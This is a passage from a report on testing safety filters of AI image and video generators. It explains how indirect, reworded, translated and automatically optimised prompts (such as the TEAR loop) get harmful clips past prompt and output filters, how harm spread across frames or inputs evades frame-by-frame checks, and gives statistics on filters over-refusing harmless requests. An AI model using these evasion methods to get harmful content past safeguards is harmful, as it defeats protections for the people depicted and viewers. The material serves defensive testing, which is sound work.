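Developers have moved away from keyword lists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes an image generator whose filters are arranged much like Sora 2's. A language model first compares the request with the content policy. A second model, trained to reason about the user's intent, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image. OpenAI used to evaluate these safeguards by matching material against a list of categories, but it now puts more weight on whether the output could do real harm.

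Reading the text and the uploads together matters because either can change the meaning of the other. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a still image of hands beside a knife, which can start a cooking video or a self-harm video depending on the prompt.

Sound needs its own checks because speech transcripts, like those Sora 2's output filter scanned, don't capture melody. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) mentions a separate safeguard against music that imitated living artists. A tester would want to check whether that safeguard still worked when the user described an artist's sound without naming the artist.

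Some researchers try to change what the model draws. Earlier methods removed a whole concept, such as "knife", from a model, so a chef in a kitchen scene might cut vegetables with bare hands. In *From Concepts to Interactions*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small add-on with pairs of safe and unsafe descriptions. As the model generates a clip, the add-on estimates how the people and objects in the scene relate to each other and weakens only the dangerous combinations. For video, it reduced the average share of unsafe frames by 41% compared with the strongest rival method. Like a filter, though, the add-on is easy to leave out of an open model.

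None of this removes the gap. Reasoning about intent helps only if the request gives some sign of it, and the filter in Cao and colleagues' study, which was a language model, blocked only a fifth of their indirect requests. A commercial monitor may well be better, but a determined user can keep trying. In the same study, automatic rewriting got 154 of the 366 blocked requests past the filter. An output filter catches some of the resulting videos, but the frames don't show whether a person consented or whether an event took place. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) found that both kinds of filter can also miss harm that lies in movement, which the next section covers.

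Potter and colleagues also tried harmful requests reworded to look innocent. Nova Reel let through 54% of these, compared with 19% of direct requests, but the share that ended in a harmful clip rose only from 8% to 11%. Luma let through 92% of the reworded requests, compared with 58% of the direct ones, while its share of harmful clips fell from 19% to 14%. The reworded requests were more complicated, and the models often failed to draw what they described. As with direct requests, the generators' limits hid part of the problem, so a team should repeat this test whenever the model improves, even if the filters haven't changed.

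### Why stricter prompt filters block legitimate work

Making the prompt filter stricter is the obvious response to indirect requests, but results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that this would also block many harmless prompts. They collected harmless prompts that sound dangerous, then wrote harmful counterparts for a sample of them. Through the API, DALL-E 3 refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts and 57.2% of the harmful ones. Through ChatGPT, it refused 51.7% of the harmless prompts and 76.3% of the harmful ones, which they think is probably because OpenAI had set stricter filters for the general public. If so, the stricter filters blocked about 19 more of every 100 harmful prompts and 33 more of every 100 harmless ones.

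These models are old, and Cheng and colleagues chose harmless prompts that filters were likely to refuse, so refusal rates for everyday requests would be much lower. Still, across the generators and topic groups, systems that were safer with harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

The extra refusals did not always make the models safer. On the topic of illegal activities, both FLUX and the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 refused harmless prompts more often than their harmful counterparts. In one pair, a request for a video game scene about drug smuggling failed, while a request for a realistic version succeeded.

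Mistaken refusals mostly affect people whose work involves violence, injury or nudity. A surgeon who wants a training clip of an operation has to mention blood and an open wound. A journalist reconstructing an attack on a market has to describe the attack, and a war film needs casualties. Saying "I am a doctor" doesn't solve the problem, because the filter can't check it and an abuser can type the same words. OVERT sorts prompts by topic, not profession, so it can't show how often any of these people are refused. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for interactive storytelling, does report an individual case, in which OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

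Automatically rewriting risky-sounding prompts before the filter reads them can reduce refusals of harmless requests, but it can also change what the user asked for. When Cheng and colleagues tried this on harmless requests about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusals fell from 74% to 3%. Only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so many users would have received a picture of something they hadn't asked for.

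Judging the output is more promising. *Safe responses matter* (2026) traces over-blocking to filters that check only the input. A filter that also checked the response refused fewer harmless requests and caught at least as many attacks. The experiments used chat models that accept images, and checking output takes more computation for video. Still, the surgeon's request and an abuser's might produce videos that differ much more than their wording does.

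### Testing with matched sets

To test whether a filter detects harm or only reacts to certain words, the team needs several descriptions of similar scenes, because a list of harmful prompts can't show the difference. The direct version names the forbidden content. The indirect version describes how that content would look on camera without naming it, and the harmless version keeps the setting and most of the objects but changes what happens. For the logo rule, the direct prompt would name the hamburger chain, the indirect one would describe the yellow arches, and the harmless one would ask for a similar roadside sign with a blue fish.

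The team should write all the prompts before running any, and keep them all. If it keeps only the indirect prompts that get past the filter, it can't calculate how many the filter stops. People who don't know which version they are reading should rate each prompt as safe or unsafe, serving as the human text judge described earlier. The rules on lawful testing still apply, so for some harms the team will have to use a mild violation or skip the test.

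Most public test material is in English. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found that 98.4% of the prompts in open safety datasets for image generators were English. Chatbot tests offer some evidence of how much this matters. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 chat models on English prompts alone and on a set with the same number of prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both times. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the three other languages. The effect of language may therefore be small for a filter built on a leading model and larger for one built on a cheaper model.

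Translation can also change how direct a prompt is, since a vague phrase in one language may have a blunt equivalent in another. *MSTS* (2025), a safety test for models that read images, used native speakers to translate 400 prompts into ten languages while viewing the original text and pictures. A video team could do the same and have new raters check that the indirect prompts are still indirect. Changing the language should affect the prompt filter much more than the output filter, which examines frames, except where the clip contains speech or writing.

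The team then runs each version several times and records which layer stopped it. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 sorts results into safe images, blocked requests and unsafe images that would have reached the user, but it groups refused prompts with rejected pictures. Testers need to separate these because the developer would fix them in different places. Harmless prompts need repeat runs too, since *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* found that some refusals disappeared on a second try.

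Suppose a team tests a rule against graphic injury with 100 scenes, each in three versions, and runs each prompt once.

| Version | Stopped by prompt filter | Stopped by output filter | Harmless clip shown | Forbidden clip shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect | 20 | 38 | 30 | 12 |
| Harmless | 15 | 2 | 82 | 1 |

Testing only the direct prompts would have given a failure rate of 1%, but the rate with indirect prompts was 12%. The prompt filter stopped 20 of the indirect prompts and 15 of the harmless ones, so it mostly reacts to the subject of the scene. The output filter stopped 38 clips made from indirect prompts, and reviewers confirmed that all of them broke the rule. It missed another 12, which is 24% of the 50 forbidden clips that the generator made from indirect prompts.

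The team also reruns the 15 refused harmless prompts on an internal version with the prompt filter off. Two produce forbidden clips, so refusing those prompts happened to prevent violations. The other 13 refusals are over-blocking.

Suppose the team makes the prompt filter stricter, and it stops 15 more of the indirect prompts and 15 more of the harmless ones, for totals of 35 and 30. If the 15 extra indirect prompts are a random sample of the 80 that used to pass, stopping them will prevent only about two of the 12 forbidden clips. Halving the output filter's miss rate would prevent six of them, but the team would then have to run the harmless set again to check whether that filter now rejects more harmless clips.

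## Harm that appears only across a sequence of frames

Output filters for video often take a few frames from the finished clip and rate each one as a separate picture. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* explains that this takes little compute and lets developers reuse existing image classifiers. The method works if at least one of those frames looks harmful by itself.

Sometimes no single frame shows the harm. Suppose a clip shows a train passenger lifting a phone out of a stranger's open bag. Each still shows only a hand, a phone and a bag. Played backwards, the same stills show the passenger putting a phone into the bag, perhaps to return it, so the theft is visible only in the order of the frames. Word order matters in a chatbot's answer too, but a text classifier normally processes the words in sequence, so it is less likely to miss harm that depends on order.

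### Three kinds of temporal risk

The temporal risk category in T2VSafetyBench covers three kinds of harm, including sequential action and dynamic variation. In sequential action, each stage looks harmless on its own but the whole action doesn't, as with the phone and the bag. In dynamic variation, one thing turns into another and the change itself causes offence. Miao and colleagues give the example of a kindly God who becomes a vengeful demon, though a picture of the demon alone would upset few people.

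In coherent context, viewers get the meaning by linking things that appear at different moments, such as lines of subtitles. The benchmark's mild example is a Times Square billboard that shows the first two letters of a swear word and then the last two.

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 rated 81.3% of Pika's clips in this category unsafe, and human reviewers rated 90.6% unsafe. For the other three generators, GPT-4 rated between 2.7% and 10.1% of clips unsafe. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to Pika's ability to generate complex movements, changing subtitles and transformations, which the other models could barely produce.

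These results are now mainly of historical interest, partly because text in generated video has improved a good deal. In ByteDance's own evaluation, the score for rendering short text rose from 2.00 for Seedance 1.5 to 3.57 for *Seedance 2.0*, while Google's Veo 3.1 scored 2.17. The billboard test is therefore worth repeating on newer models.

The 2024 figures also don't show how many of the unsafe clips were harmful only because of the order of their frames. GPT-4 received the sampled frames together, along with the original prompt, so its verdict could reflect the sequence, one bad frame or the wording of the request.

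### Spread-out prompts and harmful sequences

Research on "temporal" attacks often mixes two problems. In one, the prompt spreads a forbidden scene over several harmless-sounding moments, and the model then generates frames that are openly harmful. The prompt filter fails, but an output filter that checks individual frames can still catch the clip. In the other, no single frame is harmful but the sequence is, so a better image classifier won't help.

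The difference is easy to write down. Let the clip consist of frames *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, let *F* be a judge that looks at one frame at a time, and let *V* be a judge that watches the whole clip in order. A clip made from a spread-out prompt can have

*F*(*f*ₜ) = unsafe for at least one frame *t*.

Sequence-level harm requires

*F*(*f*ₜ) = safe for every frame *t*, and *V*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ) = unsafe.

The condition for sequence-level harm doesn't mention the prompt, which may be indirect or completely open about what it wants.

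A filter can also miss a harmful frame because it checked only the frames on either side. To an outside tester, this looks like sequence-level harm, but the developer can fix it by checking more frames.

Several studies described as "temporal" mainly concern harm that a single frame can show. *Two Frames Matter* (2026) tested commercial generators and included the benchmark's sequential-action category. It sampled one frame every half second and counted a video as unsafe if any frame was unsafe, so its success rates measure frame-level harm even in that category. *TrajShield* (2026) gives the example of a prompt about two men arguing in a parking lot, which a generator might escalate into a visible fight. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025) likens its approach to T2VSafetyBench's temporal risk, but it splits the scene in the prompt.

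Potter and colleagues do define temporal risk as sequence-level harm, and they found that even commercial models struggled with it.

### An automated search for developers

*TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, describes an automated way for developers to look for time-related failures before release. As with the indirect requests in the previous section, a test succeeds if a text judge rates the prompt safe and a video judge rates the clip unsafe.

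The system works in a loop:

1. A language model receives a harmful goal, called a seed, and writes a prompt for it.
2. The video generator under test makes a clip from the prompt.
3. Three text classifiers rate the prompt, and GPT-4o rates the clip.
4. Another model, which can take in video, receives the prompt, the clip and the judges' feedback. It revises the prompt, and the loop repeats.

He and colleagues first train the prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards. The reward rises when a hate-speech classifier is less likely to flag the prompt, and when the prompt resembles reference prompts with the desired structure over time. It also depends on how well the resulting clip matches the meaning of the harmful seed and whether the clip is coherent as a video. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version.

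None of these rewards measures whether each frame is harmless on its own. A clip that shows the harm in every frame could match the seed very well, so the training does not favor harm that appears only across the sequence.

The main experiment used 390 seeds, 65 in each of six categories: violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. TEAR succeeded on 82.3% of them with HunyuanVideo and 80.5% with Wan 2.2, both open models. The best method adapted from image testing, FLIRT, reached 57.2% and 56.4%. Prompts that TEAR optimised for one model also worked on others, with an average success rate of 76.4% over 20 pairings of five models. Three of the five models (Veo 3.1, Hailuo 2.3 and Ray 2) were commercial.

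The published success rate counts clips that GPT-4o judged harmful, while separate figures show how many prompts passed the text classifiers. About 96% of TEAR's prompts passed each classifier in the HunyuanVideo test, compared with about half of FLIRT's. If the success rate had counted only harmful clips whose prompts also passed the classifiers, TEAR's lead would probably have been larger.

#### Does TEAR find harm that depends on time?

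He et al. say that TEAR exposes weaknesses linked to the order of events. TEAR clearly finds prompts that look safe but produce harmful clips, which is useful to developers. The evidence that the harm depends on the order of events is much weaker.

Harm in most of the six categories is visible in a single frame. The case studies include a stabbing and a strangling, and an image classifier could recognise either from the right frame. The success condition doesn't require every frame to pass such a classifier. Adding that requirement would take little work, since the clips already exist, and would show how many of the 321 successes on HunyuanVideo were harmful only as a sequence.

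He et al. also conclude that the filters on commercial services can't handle harm that unfolds over time. Those services did deliver many harmful clips, but they would also have done so with a weak output filter or none at all.

The scoring also has a problem, because GPT-4o both decides whether a clip counts as a success and gives the feedback that guides the revisions. If GPT-4o tends to mistake red paint for blood, the revisions can favor prompts that produce red paint. Across the tested models, success rates were 57% to 71% without refinement and 83% to 95% after eight rounds. Some of that increase may come from prompts that exploit GPT-4o's errors. An independent judge, or people watching a sample of the clips, could measure how much.

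Repeated attempts can also make a prompt look more reliable than it is, because each run starts from new noise. If a prompt produces a forbidden clip with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* reports that its prompt search appeared to succeed 46.7% of the time when the winning prompts were scored on the same noise used to choose them. On new noise, the success rate for a single clip was 7.5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 13 attempts is about 64%. A team can legitimately report that chance if it labels it as "at least one success in 13," but the figure doesn't measure how often the chosen prompt works.

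Lucky runs can't explain most of TEAR's result, because its prompts had an average success rate of 76.4% even on different models, which had to generate new clips. But if GPT-4o also judged those clips, the transfer test would repeat any mistakes GPT-4o makes.

A developer can use TEAR to search for innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful clips. The developer can then send any clip that contains a harmful frame to the people who maintain the image classifier. The remaining clips are candidates for harm that appears only across a sequence of frames.

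### Clips in which every frame passes

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* tests for sequence-level harm. The researchers took 52 sequential-action and 71 coherent-context prompts from T2VSafetyBench and ran each four times on LTX-Video, an open model. Their output filter checked eight of each clip's 97 frames with an image classifier and blocked the clip if any of the eight scored above a threshold. They then used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to judge whether the clip as a whole was harmful, based on the same eight frames in sequence.

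For 32.7% of the sequential-action prompts, used without any rewording, at least one of the four runs produced a harmful clip that passed the filter. Searching for better wording raised the figure to 44.2%, but with only 52 prompts the difference could easily be chance. The rate for coherent context was zero. That may reflect the limits of LTX-Video more than the strength of the filter, and the rate could be higher with a generator that writes legible subtitles.

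The researchers then scored all 97 frames of each clip that had passed the filter. There were 107 such clips across four ways of wording the prompts. In 35 of them, the classifier found a harmful frame that the filter hadn't sampled. Every frame passed in the other 72, so checking every frame would have fixed about a third of the failures. With the original wording, 25.0% of the sequential-action prompts still succeeded when only clips in which every frame passed were counted.

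#### Why a frame-by-frame filter can't find them

Suppose a clip has three frames that score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for harm, and the filter blocks any clip with a frame above 0.45. The clip passes because its highest score is 0.3, and shuffling the frames doesn't change that. Shuffling also makes no difference to a filter that averages the scores, or combines them in any other way that ignores order.

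Such a filter classifies a clip the same way when its frames are shuffled. If only the original is harmful, the filter misclassifies one of the two versions, whatever threshold the developer sets.

#### What people made of the clips

The result above depends on a model's classification of what is harmful, so the researchers also asked people to rate harm. They showed 110 participants 61 of the suspect clips and 64 harmless ones. Each participant saw the clips in only one form: the ordinary video, a shuffled or reversed version, eight stills or a single frame. A harm rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

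| What participants saw | Suspect clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Shuffling makes a clip jerky and hard to follow, which could lower the ratings by itself. Reversed video gives the most informative comparison because reversal keeps the movement smooth and changes only its direction, yet it reduced blocking even more than shuffling did.

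The single-frame result is harder to interpret. Participants were asked to rate how strongly the material showed an unsafe action or meaning, in the same wording the researchers gave the automated judge. For sequential action, that wording described something that emerges only from the sequence of frames, so a careful participant could have given a single frame a low rating whatever it showed. Simply asking whether the picture was harmful would have been a better test.

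The 70.6% covers only clips that the automated judge had already selected as harmful, so it isn't the share of all such clips that people would block. Allowing for clips on which people disagreed with the judge lowers the 25.0% figure to 21.8%.

This is good evidence that ordinary prompts can produce sequence-level harm. How common it is in commercial products is unknown, since the study used its own reconstruction of a typical filter and tested no live service. Its scenarios covered accidents, hazards and self-harm. The researchers set the classifier's threshold using only 30 harmless clips, and other plausible thresholds changed the 32.7% figure to between 27% and 62%. Four other open models gave rates of 29% to 46% with the same filter, so the problem isn't limited to LTX-Video.

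### What a checker needs

#### Order, and enough frames to establish it

A model given a whole video may not use the order of its frames. X-CLIP, a model that scores how well a video matches a description, gave 168 real clips an average score of 0.2429 in their normal order and 0.2430 with their frames shuffled, so it was little better than an image classifier for judging content that depends on frame order.

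Small general-purpose models can also miss problems that appear only across a sequence of frames. *What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) swapped two neighbouring frames in short sequences and asked five open models whether anything was out of order. The best result on any of the four datasets was 57.4%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers replaced a frame with random noise instead, the best result was 99.6%. People detected the swaps 75.0% to 91.7% of the time, so the task was difficult but possible.

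One of the five was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the judge in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*. It did respond to order there, probably because reversing a whole clip is a much bigger change than swapping two neighbours. But it still rated 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of people did so for only 11%. A team that uses a cheap open model as its judge could therefore miss some sequence-level harm and raise false alarms.

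Leading models are much better at this. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from a few frames which of two everyday actions came first. In one example, someone turns on a lamp and opens a notebook. If the frames show the lamp off and the notebook closed, then the lamp on and the notebook open, both events happened but nobody can tell which came first. Adding two frames from the middle shows the order.

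When the frames showed enough to determine the order of the two actions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right order 97.7% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 96.8%. When they didn't, the correct answer was that the order was unclear, which GPT-6.1 Sol gave 96.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 91.3%. The best open model, Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode on, gave that answer 83.3% of the time, and most other open models did far worse. If the frames showed at least one of the actions, most open models chose an order anyway.

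The test used real recordings of household objects, and a filter would also have to recognise harm. Still, the test suggests that a filter built on a leading model could read order well enough, though it would cost more per clip. It also suggests letting the checker answer "unclear", so that the product could send it more frames from the gap or pass the clip to a person instead of accepting a guess.

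#### Movement, text and sound

Some harm, such as rapid flashing, depends on speed as well as order. Potter and colleagues generally gave GPT-4o ten frames from each clip, and ten stills can't show how fast a light flashes. Ordinary software can detect this by comparing the brightness of neighbouring frames at the full frame rate, without interpreting the scene.

To detect on-screen text that is harmful only when combined across frames, a checker can extract the text from each frame, remove repetitions and join the rest in order. If a billboard shows the first two letters of an insult in one frame and the last two in a later frame, joining them forms a word that a text classifier can recognise. A checker that examines each frame's text separately finds only two meaningless pairs of letters.

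Sound needs similar treatment, because a remark that is harmless over one picture can be a threat over another. A timestamped transcript lets the checker match each sentence to what was on screen. The checker also needs the audio itself to catch tone of voice and sounds such as a gunshot. *SafeLens* (2026), a paper on a video filter, notes that safety judgments often depend on how events progress and how different kinds of cue interact. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) found existing filter models weak at reasoning about both time and sound.

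Test material for these combinations is starting to appear. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) contains 11,024 attacks on generators that produce picture and sound together. Some of these attacks combine inputs that are harmless on their own.

#### The whole film

A checker that takes the order of frames into account may still examine too short a stretch of video. A filter that checks each piece of a clip as video, like the streaming filter in the previous section, can detect a harmful action within one piece but may miss one that starts in one piece and ends in the next. The same problem arises when users extend a clip over several rounds. If the product checks only the new seconds, a user could put half of the billboard's insult in the original clip and half in the extension. The product needs to check the whole video after every extension, or at least the new part together with what came just before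 it.

An order-aware checker should also work alongside the image classifier. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* reports an experimental detector that scored a harmful clip higher than a shuffled one about 74% of the time. A search for prompts that would defeat the detector lowered that figure to 52%, close to chance. But those prompts worked by producing clips that stayed harmful after shuffling, which put the harm back in single frames, where an image classifier is more likely to catch it. Using both checks limited the search's success rate to about 30%. This is only a rough indication, because the detector used the same model that had labelled the clips.

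### Testing with order-swapped pairs

A checker that blocks the clip of the phone and the bag may have detected a theft, or it may block any picture of a hand near a stranger's bag. To tell which, the team needs a harmless version for comparison, as with the matched prompts in the previous section. Here, that version is a clip with the same frames in a different order.

The team starts with clips that people consider harmful when they watch them normally. It runs every frame through the image classifier, then asks a separate group of people to rate stills from the clip without seeing the rest. Any clip with a harmful still goes into the ordinary frame-level tests.

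Next, the team makes the twin. For an action, reversing the clip usually works best because the movement stays smooth. This works with the phone and the bag, but not with pouring water or a person walking, which clearly look backwards when reversed. A checker might then pass the twin because it looks strange, without having understood either version. For a billboard or a set of subtitles, the team can swap whole shots. Random shuffling is easy to automate but makes the clip jerky, so it works better as an extra control.

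Sound complicates this, because reversed speech is gibberish. The team can test silent clips first. For clips with speech, it can cut between sentences and move each sentence together with its frames.

New raters then watch one version each, without knowing that another exists. The team keeps a pair only if the raters find the original harmful and the twin harmless, because some clips remain unpleasant in any order.

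Finally, the checker rates both versions. If it normally samples frames, the team should give it the same frames for both. Otherwise the new order may move a different frame into a sampled position, and the verdict could change for that reason alone. Feng and colleagues similarly kept the question and the number of frames the same within each matched pair.

The table shows invented results for three checkers on 100 pairs.

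| Checker | Blocks only the original | Blocks both | Blocks neither | Blocks only the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on every frame | 0 | 8 | 92 | 0 |
| Video model, strict threshold | 12 | 76 | 10 | 2 |
| Video model, normal threshold | 58 | 10 | 28 | 4 |

The strict video model blocked 88 of the 100 originals, so it would look best if the team counted only those. But it also blocked 78 of the harmless twins and told the two versions apart correctly in only 12 pairs, which suggests it is mostly reacting to what is in the scene. The same model with a normal threshold blocked fewer originals, 68, but got 58 pairs right. The image classifier got none right because its verdict doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

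The strict setting can block ordinary scenes with the same contents as a theft, such as a commuter taking a phone out of her own bag. Customers do ask for these scenes, though none ask for a reversed theft. The team should generate a separate set of them from everyday requests and count how many each checker blocks. Teams will have to make most of the test material themselves, because *The Temporal Moderation Gap* was released without any of its harmful prompts or clips.

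## Images, audio and existing video as inputs

A user who uploads a file can leave much of a request out of the prompt. A photograph supplies the place or the product, a recording supplies the speech, and the prompt only has to describe what happens. Testers therefore have to check combinations of inputs as well as the wording of prompts.

### What a current generator accepts

Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash offers most of the entry points now in use. Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), the official announcement, confirms that the 15-second limit also applies to editing. Google's developer guide has more detail on each feature but describes version 1.1, from August. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, a software directory entry, summarises Google's pages on version 1.2. The table combines the guide and the summary.

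| Entry point | Limits | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | The model decides from the prompt how to use an image, unless the user specifies its role | The prompt can refer to "this building" without naming it |
| Reference images | Up to six in version 1.2 | Users can bring together people, objects and places from unrelated pictures |
| First and last frames | 3 to 10 seconds between them | The model invents the event that connects them, which neither picture shows |
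| Reference clips | In version 1.1, up to three clips of 3 seconds each, with their sound ignored | Footage shows a person or object from more angles than one picture |
| Sound | No audio uploads in version 1.1; users describe speech, music and effects in the prompt | The harm may be in what the clip says or how it sounds |
| Uploaded clip | Up to 10 seconds in version 1.1, 15 in version 1.2 | Real footage can gain one false detail |
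| Extension | Adds 3 to 10 seconds at the end, to a total of 40 seconds in version 1.1 and 30 in version 1.2 | A harmless opening can get a harmful ending |
| Editing over several turns | Each turn changes the previous clip | Small edits can add up |

Testers should confirm these limits themselves, because the drop from 40 to 30 seconds could be a real change or a mistake in the summary. According to TrustList, Google has redirected requests for version 1.1 to version 1.2 since 3 December, so repeating an old test under the old model name now gives results for the new model.

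Test results also depend on the tester's location. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK can't edit or extend uploaded videos, and Google's filters vary by region. A team in London would find no failures in editing uploaded clips because the feature isn't available there. Access also depends on the account. Oberoi reported that at launch the Gemini app required an AI Ultra subscription for the new model, while free users could try some features in Flow and Vids.

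The model may accept types of input that the product doesn't. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists audio as an input, but the developer guide rules out audio uploads, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists audio as unsupported. Outside testers can't examine a capability that Google has switched off, so Google's staff would have to test it before switching it on. The same applies to speech editing, which Google was still testing when it published *Introducing Gemini Omni*.

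When extending a clip, earlier Google models used only its final second, whereas Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash uses up to ten seconds, according to Nangia and Fortin (2026) in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. This makes it easier to keep the characters, voices and story consistent. The model also alters some of the original's last frames to hide the join, so if a user extends real footage, part of the original section becomes artificial.

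### How harmless inputs combine

Suppose a product's rules forbid fake footage that damages a real business. A user uploads a photograph of a restaurant with its name above the door and asks for a video of customers walking out holding their stomachs. On its own, the photograph could be for an advertisement, and the prompt could be for a comedy sketch. Together they produce a video that appears to show food poisoning at a real restaurant.

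| | Customers leave smiling | Customers leave looking ill |
|---|---|---|
| Invented restaurant | Allowed | Allowed |
| Real restaurant | Allowed | Forbidden |

A filter that checks the photograph and the prompt separately passes both. A filter strict enough to stop the forbidden clip would have to reject either the photograph, which would also block the restaurant's own advertisement, or the prompt, which would also block the sketch. Adding the two risk scores might work here, but it would also tend to block unrelated inputs that are each slightly risky.

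The general condition resembles the one for sequence-level harm, with inputs in place of frames. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₖ be the inputs, and let *J* be a judge that can rate one input or several together. The harm comes from the combination if

*J*(*x*ᵢ) = safe for every input *i*, and *J*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = unsafe.

An output filter may still catch the clip if the combination produces something openly violent or sexual. The restaurant clip is harder to catch, since frames alone can't show whether an event took place.

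The four clips in the table can also be used to test a checker. If it blocks only the forbidden clip, it is probably taking both inputs into account. If it blocks every clip showing the real restaurant, it is reacting to the sign, and if it blocks both clips of ill customers, it is reacting to the illness.

### A starting picture with a text prompt

*SafeGen-Bench*, from June 2026, tests for this problem with 392 starting images, each paired with a prompt. Its ten categories are violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm, illegal activities, animal cruelty, misinformation, copyright, privacy, and celebrities and politics. GPT-4 wrote captions for possible scenes, and the researchers used the captions to search collections of photographs and video frames. They removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures by hand, had GPT-4 write a prompt for each remaining picture, and edited the prompts. Some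 scenes needed two people, so the researchers cut figures out of separate photographs and put them on one background.

GPT-4o scored how unsafe each clip was, based on several of its frames. A second model scored quality, mainly by how well the clip matched the prompt.

| Generator | Average unsafety | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
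| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 |

The unsafety figures are average ratings, so 44.5 doesn't mean 44.5% of the clips broke a rule. The researchers relied on earlier work showing that GPT's ratings correlate with human ratings.

The two commercial products, Kling and Gen-3 Turbo, had the lowest unsafety scores, partly because their filters rejected some requests. Gen-3 Turbo also followed instructions worst. In the celebrity category its unsafety score was only 10.3, but its quality score was 25.1, so many of its clips may have been safe because they didn't show what the prompt described. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between safety and quality, but it isn't a strict one, since Kling did better than I2VGen-XL on both. All five generators date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models follow instructions much better, so these scores are weak evidence about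 current products.

The researchers also ran one filter on the prompts and another on the starting images. These separate filters failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories. This may be partly because the text filter is weak, since some of the prompts are openly harmful. In the knife example from earlier, the harmful version of the prompt asks for self-harm outright, and the text filter caught only 35% of the prompts in that category. *Multi2AV-Safety* also lists the benchmark as containing cases with one harmful input and cases with none. The experiment didn't include a filter that read the picture and the prompt together, so it can't show how much such a filter would help.

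#### Why altered prompts often backfired

The researchers then altered prompts in two categories by translating them into Chinese or rewriting them automatically. The text filter caught 9% of the translated self-harm prompts, down from 35% before translation. But CogVideoX's unsafety score for those prompts also fell, from 70.8 to 32.0, and its quality score fell from 70.0 to 60.6. For misinformation prompts, translation cut the model's unsafety score from 30.6 to 1.3 and its quality score from 53.8 to 21.3. As with Potter and colleagues' reworded requests, the altered prompts got past the filter more easily, but the model often couldn't follow them.

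Open-Sora-Plan was an exception. Its self-harm score rose only from 36.4 to 37.7 after translation, and its quality score also rose slightly, so translation made the filter less effective without making the generator perform worse.

Several leading generators now come from Chinese companies, and translation into Chinese is unlikely to confuse these generators. Google says that Gemini Omni fully supports only English and that the company hasn't evaluated it in other languages.

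### Text, images, audio and video together

*Multi2AV-Safety*, first published in August 2026, covers all 11 combinations of two or more of the four input types (six pairs, four sets of three and one set of all four). The researchers tested three open models (LTX-2, MiniMax-H3 and daVinci-MagiHuman) and ByteDance's commercial Seedance 2.0. The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the intended harmful scene.

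| Inputs | Cases | LTX-2 | MiniMax-H3 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image | 1,849 | 87% | 77% | 37% |
| Text, audio | 1,700 | 89% | not tested | 53% |
| Text, video | 1,300 | 92% | 76% | 42% |
| Image, audio | 1,500 | 99% | 65% | 21% |
| Image, video | 1,200 | 92% | 75% | 18% |
| Audio, video | 1,300 | 98% | 67% | 15% |
| Text, image, audio | 475 | 88% | 73% | 49% |
| Text, image, video | 325 | 85% | 79% | 48% |
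| Text, audio, video | 375 | 84% | 81% | 66% |
| Image, audio, video | 325 | 93% | 70% | 6% |
| All four | 675 | 89% | 80% | 36% |
| Total | 11,024 | 92% | 73% | 34% |

Seedance and MiniMax-H3 both failed most often with a combination of text, audio and video. LTX-2 and daVinci-MagiHuman failed most often with an image and audio. DaVinci-MagiHuman produced the intended harm in 79% of the 5,024 cases it could run. A team can't assume that the worst combination for one product will be the worst for another.

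Across all the combinations that included text, Seedance failed in 45% of cases, compared with 17% for those without. It may check uploaded files more strictly than prompts, or it may have trouble producing a particular scene without written directions. LTX-2 showed the opposite pattern, failing in 89% of cases with text and 97% without.

The researchers tested Seedance only once on each of 11,024 cases. It returned no video for 3,804 of them, and the researchers counted all of these as refusals. Of the 7,220 clips it returned, 52% were harmful.

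#### Cases in which every input is harmless

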